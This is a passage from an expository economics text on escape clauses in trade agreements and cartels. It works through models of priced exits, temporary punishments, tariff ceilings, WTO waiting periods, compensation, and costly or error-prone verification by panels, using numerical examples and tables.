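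Work on cartels had already raised this issue. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, found that firms gain most from cheating in booms but find it harder to collude in recessions, when they have less future profit to protect. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, showed that prices can still fall in booms when shocks persist, but only for certain combinations of patience and number of firms. Bagwell and Staiger expected their 1990 result to hold under persistent shocks too, because persistence overturns it only if governments are patient, and politicians tend to have short horizons.

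In a second study from 2013, Bown and Crowley found that between 1988 and the autumn of 2008, the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea increased import protection when their economies were weak. Economists disagree about how general this pattern is. Unemployed workers and struggling firms pressing harder for protection would produce the same pattern, so it supports the 2003 model less directly than the American tariff results support the 1990 model.

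The choice of exit also depends on how long the change lasts. If $\theta$ rises permanently and $V$ does not, the parties need a permanently smaller promise, and a temporary suspension only postpones the problem. The EU's move from an expiring steel safeguard to renegotiated quotas is consistent with this.

### Forgiving a breach

The parties can also leave the promise unchanged, let a country break it in a crisis, and keep the punishment short. Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection* (1995), interpret GATT's weak enforcement this way, as a means of coping with interest groups whose demands for protection vary unpredictably. In Rosendorff and Milner's summary of the argument, uncertainty about domestic politics leads governments to choose shorter punishments, which reduces cooperation.

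In the earlier example with temptations of 3 in ordinary years and 8 in a crisis, permanent punishment costs each country 6. If cooperation stays worth 2 per period, at the same discount factor of 0.75, a punishment of $T$ periods costs

$$2\,(0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots + 0.75^T).$$

If cooperation stops for two periods, the country loses about 2.6, which is too little to deter cheating in an ordinary year. If it stops for three, the country loses about 3.5, which is enough. In a crisis the country still breaks its promise, but cooperation resumes after three periods instead of ending forever.

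The punishment works like an exit fee set above the ordinary temptation but below the crisis temptation, so a country would breach only in a crisis. But the partner loses 3.5 as well, on top of the harm from the breach itself. Under an escape clause with a set price, the country in crisis could pay just over 3 and cooperation would resume in the next period.

A shorter punishment can also sustain only smaller promises. Bagwell and Staiger note that a temporary punishment has the same effect as a permanent one with a lower discount factor. In this example, the three-period punishment deters as much as a permanent one would at a discount factor of 0.63. The shorter punishment reduces the loss from 6 to 3.5, which lowers the largest sustainable promise, $\sqrt{V/\theta}$, by about 24 per cent.

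### What the others have to see

These three ways of absorbing a shock need different information.

| Response to high temptation | What the other parties must observe | What happens in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Priced escape clause | That the party left and that it paid | One party suspends its promise and bears the price |
| Relaxed promise | How high the temptation is, before anyone acts | The parties cooperate less, and nobody breaks a promise |
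| Short punishment | That a party broke its promise | Cooperation stops for a while and both sides lose |

Relaxing the promise avoids both payment and punishment, but it requires the most information. Each firm in the cartel sees demand before setting its price, and each government sees the trade volume before setting its tariff. Without this shared information, the others couldn't tell a permitted relaxation from cheating. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, a surge in trade also tempts both countries equally, so they can relax together. When political pressure hits only one government, the other has to accept a one-sided relaxation and count on similar treatment later.

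A short punishment requires the least information, since nobody has to know why a party broke its promise or confirm that it paid. But the parties still have to recognise a breach. If they see only market outcomes, a bad shock can look like cheating and set off a punishment that nobody deserves. In Chisik's model of trade agreements, outside shocks cause periodic trade wars even when neither country wants to abandon the agreement. Keeping the punishment short limits the harm from these mistakes.

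The choice also affects how well an agreement seems to work. Even if they face the same shocks, governments that relax their promises in a crisis will have a perfect record of compliance, while those that rely on short punishments will have a record of violations and trade wars. However, relaxation works only for shocks that everyone can see, and political pressure is usually hidden.

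## What stops a party from inventing an emergency that nobody can check?

In 1994, governments agreed to phase out their quotas on textile imports over ten years. When the last quotas were about to expire at the end of 2004, Americans were still arguing over what to do for their textile workers, and China could not know how much pressure Washington was under. Bagwell and Staiger use this example in their 2005 paper on how to design an escape clause for hidden pressure. Their argument applies even if outsiders can see that the pressure exists, as long as they can't verify how strong it is.

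In the model, each of two countries imports one good from the other. A tariff of $t$ raises the price at home by $4t/7$, lowers the price that foreign exporters receive by $3t/7$, and stops trade altogether when it reaches $1/6$. Without tariffs the price is $4/7$, so a tariff of 0.1 is about 17 per cent of it. As before, $\gamma$ is the weight that a government gives to profits, here only those of firms that compete with imports. Each government draws a new $\gamma$ every period and keeps it to itself. The tariff it would choose alone, $t^N$, and the tariff that maximises the two governments' joint payoff, $t^E$, are

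$$t^N = \frac{8\gamma-5}{4(17-2\gamma)}, \qquad t^E = \frac{4(\gamma-1)}{25-4\gamma}.$$

Let $\gamma$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 1.6.

| Pressure ($\gamma$) | Tariff the government prefers | Jointly efficient tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| 1.6 | 0.141 | 0.129 |

A government under more pressure should have a higher tariff, and even its partner would agree if the partner expected the same treatment when under pressure itself. But every government wants a tariff above the efficient level, because foreigners bear part of the cost.

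### Cheating that shows and cheating that doesn't

Suppose an agreement allows a government to charge a tariff of 0.06 under light pressure and 0.13 under heavy pressure. If the government charges 0.15, its partner can see that it has broken the rules. If it charges 0.13 under light pressure, it has also cheated, but its partner can't tell from the tariff, because an honest government under heavy pressure would charge the same. Bagwell and Staiger call the visible kind of cheating an off-schedule deviation and the hidden kind an on-schedule deviation.

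Patient governments can deter visible cheating by threatening to end cooperation, but hidden cheating would never trigger that threat. The rule itself therefore has to be incentive compatible, meaning that each government does best by reporting its true level of pressure. This rules out any agreement in which the tariff falls as pressure rises, because governments under heavy pressure would then claim to be under little.

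### An exact tariff or a ceiling

The simplest way to remove the incentive to lie is to ignore pressure and fix one exact tariff. The best fixed tariff, 0.061 in the example, is the efficient tariff for average pressure.

A ceiling of 0.061 would already be an improvement, because governments with pressure below about 1.08 would choose a lower tariff, and both they and their partners would gain. The negotiators can do better still by raising the ceiling, because it constrains only governments that want to exceed it, and these are under more pressure than average. The best ceiling is therefore the efficient tariff for the average pressure among the governments it constrains. That ceiling is 0.094. It constrains every government with pressure above 1.3, and their average pressure is 1.45, for which the efficient tariff is 0.094.

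WTO tariff promises are ceilings too, and governments often charge less than the maximum.

But under the ceiling, a government under light pressure can still charge more than the efficient tariff. With pressure of 1.15, it charges 0.071 when 0.029 would be efficient. By the paper's payoff formulas, the best ceiling achieves only about 7 per cent of what the two governments could gain by moving from no agreement to fully efficient tariffs. The best exact tariff is worse than no agreement. It makes a government under no pressure charge more than it wants and limits one under extreme pressure to less than half the efficient tariff.

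An agreement worth so little is also hard to enforce. A government with pressure of 1.6 is the most tempted to break the ceiling openly, because it would prefer to charge 0.141. If open cheating ends cooperation forever, the discount factor must be at least about 0.97 to deter it. Less patient governments can agree on a higher ceiling, which reduces both the temptation to cheat and the value of the agreement. A ceiling of 0.12 is enforceable with a discount factor as low as about 0.94, but below about 0.92 no ceiling that constrains anybody is enforceable. More governments charge less than the maximum under a higher ceiling, so cooperation that is hard to sustain can look like good behaviour.

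### Why a second ceiling adds nothing if it is free

With an escape clause, the governments keep a ceiling for ordinary times and agree on a higher one for times of heavy pressure. A government that claims heavy pressure may charge anything up to the higher ceiling, and using the clause costs nothing. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause can't improve on a single well-chosen ceiling.

A government that is supposed to stay under the lower ceiling but wants to exceed it will claim to be under heavy pressure. Its partner can't disprove the claim, and the higher ceiling lets it charge the tariff it prefers, or at least one closer to it. Claims can therefore be honest only if the lower ceiling constrains none of the governments assigned to it, in which case everyone behaves as if the higher ceiling were the only one. The only other arrangement, which assigns the lower ceiling to governments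 under heavy pressure, also fails because those governments would deny the pressure.

For example, if the ceiling is 0.094 in normal times and 0.12 in an emergency, a government with pressure of 1.35 wants a tariff of about 0.101, so it claims an emergency and charges that. Half of all governments have pressure above 1.3, and all of them claim an emergency. The negotiators end up with a ceiling of 0.12, higher than they wanted, and lose more than half of the agreement's gain.

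The proof depends on the pressure being private information, because others could refuse false claims if they could see it. It also depends on the clause setting a ceiling, because a false claim could backfire if the clause required an exact tariff.

### Having to charge the full amount

Suppose the ordinary ceiling stays at 0.094, but a government that uses the clause must charge exactly 0.141, the tariff that a government with pressure of 1.6 prefers. A government under moderate pressure would then have to protect its industry more than it wants to if it used the clause. In this model, a government's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the actual tariff and its preferred one, so it is indifferent between the two tariffs when its preferred tariff is halfway between them, at a pressure of about 1.45. Only governments under more pressure than that use the clause.

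This separates the two groups but does a lot of harm. A government just above the cut-off wants a tariff of 0.118 but has to charge 0.141, which hurts both itself and its partner. The efficient tariff is about 0.094. In the example, where a quarter of all governments would use the clause, the harm is larger than the entire gain from the ordinary ceiling.

Bagwell and Staiger defend the arrangement on the grounds that it makes the agreement easier to enforce. Governments with the most reason to break the ceiling openly can use the clause instead, which in the example cuts the largest temptation to break it by about three-quarters. If extreme pressure is very rare, the excessive tariffs do little harm on average, and the clause might save an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

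WTO safeguards don't force anyone to charge a minimum. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that something similar may happen anyway, because a government that uses an escape clause gains discretion and may then give in to its industries more than it would have wanted in advance. They cite Robert Staiger and Guido Tabellini, who compared American tariff decisions under the GATT escape clause with the tariff promises the United States made in the Tokyo Round of trade talks. The escape-clause decisions appeared overprotective by the government's own earlier standards.

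### Paying more for a higher tariff

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government incurs the same fixed penalty whenever it uses the escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger instead model a payment that rises with the tariff and goes to the exporting government. They find a payment schedule under which every government chooses the efficient tariff for the political pressure it actually faces.

In this model, if the payment starts from zero, that schedule works out as the harm done to the exporting country:

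$$T(t) = \frac{3t(1-3t)}{49}.$$

A government that has to pay this amount weighs its own gain against its partner's loss, so the tariff that is best for it is also best for the two together. In the invented example at the start, no single price could avoid every mistake because there were two levels of harm. Here the harm depends only on the tariff, which everybody can see, so the payment can match the harm exactly without anyone knowing how much pressure the government is under.

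The payment compensates the other government, so it doesn't reduce their joint payoff. But the government that owes it can now cheat openly by both charging its preferred tariff and refusing to pay. At a pressure of 1.6, refusing to pay would account for 98 per cent of its gain from cheating. Under Bagwell and Staiger's Proposition 5, fully efficient tariffs are still self-enforcing if the governments are patient enough.

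In the example, the discount factor has to be at least about 0.91, which is lower than the 0.97 needed for the best ceiling. The temptation to cheat is almost four times as large with efficient tariffs, but the agreement is worth about 13 times as much, so the governments have far more to lose.

But GATT and the WTO have never required governments to pay each other cash. A treasury might also find the amounts hard to accept, since at the highest pressure the payment is about 16 per cent more than the tariff brings in. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis had proposed a similar scheme in 1991 that limited payments to the tariff revenue, but they assumed it would be enforced. Payments also would not stop industries from lobbying to trigger the clause, as Buzard objected.

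Voluntary export restraints once gave governments a rough substitute for cash, because the exporting country's firms collected the higher price. Bagwell and Staiger count this in favour of GATT's tolerance of such restraints. The WTO agreement bans them, but a footnote lets the exporting country administer a safeguard quota if both sides agree, so its firms may still collect the higher price.

Compensation and retaliation can also be read as transfers, since both make the importing country worse off and the exporting country better off. In that case, the WTO weakened the deterrent when it suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years of some safeguards. A government that needs protection for only three years may give its partners nothing in return.

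### Waiting to use the clause again

The WTO added a different deterrent at the same time, a waiting period between safeguards on the same product. Bagwell and Staiger offer the first formal argument for such a rule.

A simplified version of the rule bans a government from using the clause in two consecutive periods. After using the higher ceiling, a government must go back to the ordinary one for a period, so it risks facing a worse emergency while the clause is unavailable. A government under light pressure has the most to gain by waiting, because its next emergency is likely to be worse than the current one.

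Take an ordinary ceiling of 0.094, a higher ceiling only slightly above it, and governments so patient that next period matters as much as this one. Let $g$ be the pressure at which a government is indifferent between using the clause and saving it. Then

$$g - 1.3 = \frac{1.6-g}{0.6}\times\frac{1.6-g}{2}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the pressure exceeds 1.3, the level at which a government first wants a higher tariff. The right side is the chance that next period's pressure will exceed $g$, multiplied by the average excess when it does. The solution is about 1.35. Without the waiting period, every government with pressure above 1.3 would use the clause.

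So the rule deters only governments with pressure between 1.3 and 1.35. Deterring them raises the average pressure among governments that do use the clause to 1.476, just above the 1.45 for which the ordinary ceiling is already efficient, so a slightly higher tariff for this group raises the joint payoff. Bagwell and Staiger prove that the gain is always positive when pressure is uniformly distributed, the gap between the ceilings is small and the governments are patient, but they don't prove it for every distribution.

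A wider gap deters more governments, because the higher tariff is more than those under moderate pressure want. The table compares the arrangements in the example, again for very patient governments, on a scale where no agreement is 0 and efficient tariffs in every period are 100.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Exact tariff of 0.061 | −15% |
| Ceiling of 0.094 | 7% |
| The same ceiling, with free use of a second ceiling of 0.12 | 3% |
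| The same ceiling, with a clause that requires exactly 0.141 | −4% |
| The same ceiling, with a second ceiling of 0.105 and a waiting period | 9% |
| Payment equal to the harm | 100% |

The waiting period improves on a plain ceiling by about a fifth but does much worse than a payment. One reason is that each use of the clause blocks it in the next period, however bad that period turns out to be, and in the last variant governments use the clause in 27 per cent of periods. The rule also relies on governments caring about whether they can use the clause later. A cabinet that expects to lose the next election gives up very little by using it, because the wait will fall on its successor.

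The WTO's version is more finely graded than the model's. A government that protects an industry for longer has to wait longer, so the penalty rises with use, as a payment would. The two-year minimum makes the penalty relatively heavy for short measures, since a single year of protection requires two years of waiting. As an exception, a government may repeat a measure of up to 180 days one year after the previous one began, provided it hasn't applied more than two to the same product in five years. Developing countries wait only half as long as their measure lasted, but still at least two years.

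Until the middle of 2034, the rule bars the EU from imposing another safeguard on the steel products it protected for eight years, but the EU loses little while its renegotiated quotas restrict the same trade.

### Paying with future advantages

Governments that won't pay each other in cash might use tariffs instead. The obvious way is to let the partner raise its own tariff at the same time, as GATT did. Martin and Vergote (2008), in *On the role of retaliation in trade agreements*, prove that this always falls short of full efficiency. A country's efficient tariff depends only on the pressure on its own government, so a tariff that must also punish another country's tariff will often be at the wrong level.

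Punishing everyone after someone claims an emergency often doesn't help either. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) studies a cartel whose members can't see each other's production costs. The cartel would earn most if the firm with the lowest cost made all the sales, but then every firm would claim to have low costs. The firms could discourage this by starting a price war whenever someone charges a low price. For patient firms and most common distributions of costs, however, the price wars would lose the cartel at least as much profit as it would gain from knowing which firm has the lowest cost. The best symmetric scheme is then for every firm to charge the same price, whatever its costs.

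In the paper's example with two firms, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and buyers willing to pay 1, each firm expects a profit of 0.25 under the rigid price and about 0.17 if they compete. If the firms are too impatient to keep to a rigid price, the best scheme may let a firm with very low costs undercut the others without punishment. The paper also calls this an escape clause. It is there to keep the cartel from breaking up over a price cut the firm would have made anyway, not because exits are useful.

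This problem for escape clauses depends on the punishment falling on everyone equally. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) drops that restriction. A firm that admits to high costs gives up sales today and receives a larger share of the market later. Future market share works like money, because one firm gains what another loses. If costs can take only discrete values, the cartel can earn as much as it would if firms knew each other's costs, at some discount factor below 1.

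Martin and Vergote apply the idea to trade. In their scheme, one government at a time is favoured and may set somewhat higher tariffs than its partner. When the favoured government reports heavy pressure, it gets a higher tariff now but is more likely to lose its favoured position in the next period. When the other government reports heavy pressure, it becomes less likely to gain that position. As the governments become more patient, agreements built on one-sided retaliation of this general kind can come arbitrarily close to full efficiency without cash payments. If tariffs are the only instrument, agreements cannot come that close without such retaliation.

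Under this argument, delaying retaliation is not in itself a defect in the WTO's rules, but exempting shorter safeguards from it entirely is. The scheme is demanding for governments, though. They have to exchange reports, agree on a random device that nobody controls, and direct the later tariffs at the one country that used the clause. Antidumping duties can target one country, but safeguards can't, because they have to apply to imports from every source. Complaints of dumping rose from 69 in 1980 to 246 in 1998, and Martin and Vergote take evidence that governments use antidumping to retaliate as a sign that they have found a substitute for the missing payments. Rosendorff and Milner's explanation, that antidumping is simply the least burdensome exit, fits the rise in numbers equally well.

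All of these schemes assume that pressure in one period does not predict pressure in the next. If pressure persists, the waiting period loses its effect. If pressure never changed, a government would have no reason to save the clause for a worse emergency, and every government that wanted a higher tariff would use the clause every second period. Persistence also gives governments a new reason to exaggerate the pressure they face. Bagwell (2009) points out in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* that a low tariff then reveals that a government is under little pressure and unlikely to retaliate effectively if its partner cheats. To hide this weakness, the government may charge a higher tariff than it would otherwise want.

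## When is it worth having a third party check the claim?

Somebody can often find out, at a cost, how much pressure a government is really under, although none of these schemes allows for it. Auditors can go through a firm's books, and a trade authority can collect evidence of injury. Economists ask which claims are worth the expense of checking.

### Who asks for the check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models two parties who share a risk. One has an uncertain income that only it can see. Before the income arrives, the parties agree how much that party will pay the other and when the income will be checked. A check reveals the income exactly but uses up resources. Once the party knows its income, it decides whether to ask for a check.

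Without a check, the informed party pays the smallest amount the agreement allows, so the agreement has to set one fixed payment for all unchecked incomes. The party will ask for a check only if the payment after the check plus the cost of the check is less than the fixed payment. It therefore asks when it has bad news to prove, and under Townsend's assumptions this happens only when its income falls below a cut-off.

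With ordinary debt, a firm pays its lenders a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, opens its books and pays less. An insurance deductible follows the same logic, because small losses aren't worth the cost of proving. In Townsend's example, the parties check everything when checks are free and nothing when a check costs as much as the insurance payment. At costs in between, the cut-off for checking can fall anywhere between those extremes.

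Townsend also shows that checking a random share of claims can be better than checking them all, because the risk of a check may be enough to deter false claims. In the earlier trade example, a government gains 3 by leaving in an ordinary year and values future cooperation at 6, so it would accept a penalty of up to 6 rather than leave the agreement. If the penalty for a false claim exposed by a check is 6, the institution needs to check only slightly more than half of claims. Townsend notes that if there were no limit on how severely cheats could be punished, the share could fall almost to zero. It can't fall that far between governments, because a government facing too large a penalty would leave.

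### Discretion up to a ceiling, proof above it

Beshkar and Bond apply Townsend's idea to tariffs. A government may charge any tariff up to a ceiling without justifying it. To go higher, it must pay for an investigation that reveals the political pressure it faces, and it may then charge the jointly efficient tariff for that pressure. The model leaves out compensation, so only the investigation keeps the government honest about the pressure.

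Let $W(t,\theta)$ be the two governments' joint payoff from a tariff $t$ when pressure is $\theta$. The ceiling is $t^B$, the efficient tariff is $t^E(\theta)$, and an investigation costs $c$. The best agreement permits an escape only above the pressure $\theta_M$ at which

$$W(t^E(\theta_M),\theta_M) - c = W(t^B,\theta_M).$$

Below that level, a better tariff isn't worth the cost of the investigation. The importing government would also like to use the escape clause at lower pressures, because it ignores the harm to exporters. The agreement therefore has to refuse some governments that would be willing to pay for an investigation. Beshkar and Bond liken this to the WTO's requirement that injury be "serious".

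As in Bagwell and Staiger's model, the best ceiling is the efficient tariff for the average pressure among the governments it constrains. But the governments under the most pressure now escape, which lowers that average and therefore the best ceiling. If investigations become cheaper, more governments escape and the ceiling can fall further, so a high ceiling and the option to escape are substitutes.

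An invented example shows how the choice between them depends on the cost of checking and the harm to partners. Pressure $s$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the efficient level of protection equals $s$. The government wants $s + d$, where $d$ increases with the harm its protection does to its partners. The joint loss is the square of the distance between actual and efficient protection, plus $c$ for each investigation.

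If the negotiators slightly raise the ceiling in an agreement that uses both kinds of flexibility, a few more governments can choose freely, and each overshoots by $d$, at a loss of $d^2$. The same number of governments no longer need an investigation, which saves $c$ each. If $c$ is less than $d^2$, the negotiators should therefore lower the ceiling until no government can choose freely. If $c$ is greater, they should raise it until no government needs to escape. As long as $d$ and $\sqrt{c}$ are below one half, the first case leads to a ceiling of $\sqrt{c}$ with escapes above a pressure of $2\sqrt{c}$, and the second to a ceiling of $1-d$ with no escapes.

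| Cost of an investigation | Best rule when $d = 0.2$ | Best rule when $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ceiling of 0.1, escape above 0.2 | Ceiling of 0.1, escape above 0.2 |
| 0.09 | Ceiling of 0.8, no escape | Ceiling of 0.3, escape above 0.6 |
| 0.20 | Ceiling of 0.8, no escape | Ceiling of 0.6, no escape |

An investigation costing 0.09 is worth having only when protection does a lot of harm. Beshkar and Bond prove a similar either-or result when pressure is uniformly distributed and the government's preferred tariff moves closer to the efficient one as pressure rises. Under other conditions, the best agreement may combine discretion and escapes.

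In their model, the harm depends on the importer's market power, meaning its ability to push down the price foreign exporters receive. More market power should bring lower ceilings and more escapes, although this can reverse for an importer so large that it has little trade with the rest of the world.

WTO data fit the main prediction. In 2007, governments set tariffs below their ceilings on 54 per cent of product lines, but these lines made up only 22 per cent of imports. Beshkar and Bond compare product lines near the bottom and the top of the range of market power. From the bottom to the top, the probability that a government ever set a tariff below its ceiling falls from 81 to 67 per cent or from 89 to 59 per cent, depending on how they measure market power. The probability of a safeguard rises from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent or from 0.05 to 1 per cent. The ceilings are better evidence than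 the safeguards, because safeguards are rare and large importers may use them more often only because they have the staff to run investigations.

### When to check the middle instead of the top

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, study a principal who faces a better-informed agent biased towards higher actions. They find that if the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent either chooses any action up to the threshold or asks for a check and gets the efficient action. At higher costs, the principal may do better to check only intermediate actions and let the agent take some high ones unchecked.

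The invented example shows how this can work. Let $d$ be 0.2, and let each investigation cost the institution 0.04. The best ceiling with an escape clause and the best plain ceiling then both result in a loss of about 0.029 per period. Now suppose a government may choose protection of either 0.2 or 0.8 without an investigation but must prove its case for anything in between. Governments with pressure below 0.3 choose 0.2, those above 0.55 choose 0.8, and only those in the middle ask for an investigation. The average loss falls to 0.022.

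As with Bagwell and Staiger's exact tariff, the high option needs no check because it is more protection than a government under moderate pressure wants. But a government with pressure of 0.5 would still rather take 0.8 than its efficient level of 0.5, so the agreement has to offer it 0.6 after the investigation. By then, everyone knows that 0.5 would be better for the two sides combined. If the institution then lowers the figure to 0.5, governments in that position will stop asking for investigations and take 0.8.

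The threshold rule is therefore always best when the principal can't commit to inefficient outcomes of this kind, as Halac and Yared show. It is also best in the example when an investigation costs only 0.01, because leaving the high option unchecked then saves too little to make up for the resulting errors.

### When the check makes mistakes

Investigators can accept a false claim (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). In the same trade example, where temptation is 3 in an ordinary year and 8 in a crisis, if no one checks the claim, exit has to cost at least 3 and at most 6, and a government in a real crisis pays that cost every time.

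Now let the government leave first and a panel rule afterwards, with a penalty only if the panel rejects the claim. The panel accepts a false claim with probability $\alpha$ and rejects a true one with probability $\beta$. To deter false claims, the penalty has to be at least

$$p = \frac{3}{1-\alpha},$$

and a government in a real crisis then pays $\beta p$ on average.

| False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Lowest penalty that deters | Average payment in a real crisis |
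|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 3.75 | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | 3 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 20% | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 3 |

If the panel sometimes accepts false claims, the penalty has to be higher, and if it sometimes rejects genuine ones, honest governments pay that penalty more often. A panel that decides by tossing a coin is no better than a flat price of 3. A panel that makes each mistake 20 per cent of the time cuts the honest government's average payment by 2.25. If the price is a deadweight cost, the panel is worth having as long as it costs less than 2.25 per genuine claim. If the price goes to the injured partner, a lower payment saves the two sides nothing in total, so the panel is much harder to justify.

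A panel that accepts more than half of all false claims can't deter them with a penalty alone, because the penalty would have to exceed 6. Adding a charge on every claim can make up the difference. Suppose the panel accepts 60 per cent of false claims and rejects 20 per cent of true ones. With a charge of 1 on each claim and a further penalty of 5 after a rejection, a dishonest government would pay 3 on average and an honest one 2. Even a panel this inaccurate reduces what honest governments pay, although some payment is still needed.

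### Panels in place of automatic retaliation

Beshkar (2010), in *Trade skirmishes safeguards*, explains why the WTO changed GATT's escape clause, using a model with a dispute panel that makes mistakes but is right more than half the time. Under GATT, a country that used the clause could expect equivalent retaliation every time, which Beshkar finds is more than it takes to keep governments honest. In the WTO version of the model, the partner may retaliate only if the panel rejects the claim.

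If the rule works, only governments under real pressure use the clause, so retaliation happens only when the panel wrongly rules against an honest government. With a panel that is right 80 per cent of the time, retaliation is one-fifth as frequent as under GATT. Because retaliation is rarer, governments can also allow each other higher tariffs in an emergency.

The size of the retaliation depends on the negotiated tariffs, so governments can't simply raise the penalty to make up for an inaccurate panel. If the panel's accuracy falls below a certain level, they have to accept less efficient tariffs to deter false claims. Below a second, lower level, the best agreement sets the same tariff for ordinary times and emergencies, so the panel has nothing to decide. Automatic retaliation works better than the panel when the panel's accuracy is below a threshold between these two levels.

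Even a good panel benefits governments more than their citizens. Beshkar finds that the WTO's escape clause does worse than GATT's when consumers count as much as protected producers, because the harm from higher emergency tariffs outweighs the benefit of less retaliation.

*Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar 2016) models an agreement in which an arbitrator decides how much a government owes and the two sides can renegotiate. In this model, the retaliation needed to keep governments honest is smaller than the harm to exporters. This is consistent with Bagwell and Staiger's payment equal to the harm, because a cash payment only transfers money, while retaliation destroys trade. Requiring the exporter's consent to every escape therefore leads to too much retaliation, because the exporter will insist on at least full compensation.

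### A verifier that takes sides

WTO panels rule at least partly against the defending government in a large majority of cases. In Beshkar's 2016 model, this can be good design. The arbitrator should authorise only a small departure from the agreed tariff even when the evidence favours the defendant, which limits what a government can gain from a false claim that the evidence happens to support.

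Beshkar's 2010 paper finds that an accurate panel should lean towards the government seeking protection and an inaccurate one towards free trade. In the numerical example with a penalty fixed at 5, the panel has to reject 60 per cent of false claims to deter them. If it rejects 95 per cent, it can give claimants the benefit of the doubt and so reject fewer honest claims. If it rejects only half, it has to become stricter.

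Either kind of panel has to stick to its standard, which is hard because every claim is genuine when deterrence works. A panel that understood this would ignore unfavourable evidence and accept every claim, which would make false claims worthwhile again. For a related class of problems, earlier work had found no advantage in committing to a decision rule beforehand. Silva (2020) shows in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* that this finding depends on perfectly accurate evidence.

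Capture does more harm when the panel accepts every claim than when it rejects every claim. A panel that accepts every claim makes the clause useless, because governments can exit without a penalty or a real check. If the panel rejects every claim, all governments that exit face the same penalty, but honest ones can still use the clause as long as the penalty is below 6.

Suppose the panel with 20 per cent error rates has a one-in-four chance of being controlled by the claimant, in which case it accepts any claim. The penalty needed to deter false claims rises from 3.75 to 5. Honest governments still pay 0.75 on average because they incur the larger penalty less often, so the problem can't be detected from their average payments. If the chance of capture rises to 40 per cent, the penalty would have to be 6.25, and deterrence fails.

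Raising the penalty also gives claimants more reason to capture the panel, since a claimant would pay up to the full penalty to turn a rejection into an approval. A charge on every claim avoids this problem if the panel cannot waive it, but honest governments have to pay it too.

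## Should the price be paid to the injured party or simply lost?

How high the price of exit should be depends on whether the injured party receives it or nobody does.

Let $b$ again be a party's temptation, $p$ the price of exit and $h$ the harm to the other party. The party leaves when $b > p$. The yardstick is a promise that both parties always keep. If the price is a compensatory transfer, an exit changes the joint payoff by $b - h$, so the average gain per period is

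$$\Pr(b>p)\times\big(E[b \mid b>p]-h\big).$$

This is largest at $p = h$, because the party then leaves only when it gains more than the other loses. If the price is a deadweight cost, an exit changes the joint payoff by $b - p - h$, and the average gain is

$$\Pr(b>p)\times\big(E[b-p \mid b>p]-h\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the average amount by which temptation exceeds the price among parties that leave. This average must be larger than $h$ for an escape clause with a lost price to be better than a promise that both parties always keep.

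Raising a lost price slightly deters parties whose temptation was only just above it. They would have gained almost nothing after paying, so each exit they forgo saves the two sides $h$. But the increase also takes a little more from everyone who still leaves. If $f(p)$ is the probability density of temptation at the price, the increase is worthwhile when

$$h\,f(p) > \Pr(b>p).$$

With a harm of 6, raising a lost price increases the joint payoff only if each unit of increase deters more than a sixth of the remaining exits. For many common distributions of temptation, the share deterred grows as the price rises. The joint payoff then falls at first and recovers later, so the best lost price is either zero or too high for anyone to pay. A price in between can be best when the share shrinks as the price rises, which happens if temptation is usually small but occasionally enormous.

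### Even temptations and extreme ones

Suppose leaving harms the other party by 6 and the temptation to leave is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With a transfer of 6, the party leaves in 40 per cent of periods and gains on average 2 more than the other loses, for a joint gain of 0.8 per period. With a lost price $p$, the party's average gain from leaving, net of the price, is $(10-p)/2$. This is never more than 5, which is less than the harm of 6, so no lost price produces a joint gain. Free exit loses 1 per period, and a lost price of 4 loses 1.8. Although that price deters some harmful exits, the party still leaves in 60 per cent of periods and pays 4 each time.

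Now suppose that temptation is at least 1 and exceeds any higher level $k$ with probability $1/k^2$. It is below 2 in three-quarters of periods but above 10 in one period out of 100. The average excess over a price of $p$ is then $p$ itself, so any lost price above 6 gains something. The gain per period is

$$\frac{1}{p^2}(p-6),$$

which is largest at a price of 12. The party pays that price once in 144 periods, when its temptation averages 24. After the lost 12 and the harm of 6, a gain of 6 remains, or 1/24 per period.

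| Price of exit | Gain per period, even temptation | Gain per period, extreme temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of 6 | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| Lost price of 6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Lost price of 12 | 0 (never used) | 1/24 |

A price that is simply lost achieves less than one paid to the injured party, and how much less depends on how quickly large temptations become rare. If the probability that the temptation exceeds $k$ is $1/k^a$, the best lost price is $a$ times the harm and achieves $a^{-a}$ of the best transfer's gain. That is 54 per cent for $a = 1.5$, 25 per cent for $a = 2$ and 4 per cent for $a = 3$.

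A lost price works better when crisis temptations are much larger than ordinary ones. In the earlier two-country example, where temptation was either 1 or 10 and the harm was 5, a lost price just above 1 gained 0.4 per period, compared with 0.5 for a transfer of 5. A lost price therefore suits emergencies that are rare and very large, especially if there are few moderate ones.

Setting such a price requires knowledge the negotiators are unlikely to have, because the best price when the payment is lost depends on the most extreme cases. If a period is a year, the negotiators would set the price of 12 for an event that occurs once in 144 years. If they had misjudged the distribution and $a$ were 3 instead of 2, that price would gain nothing. A transfer equal to the harm is safe whatever the distribution of temptation, because every exit it allows is worth making.

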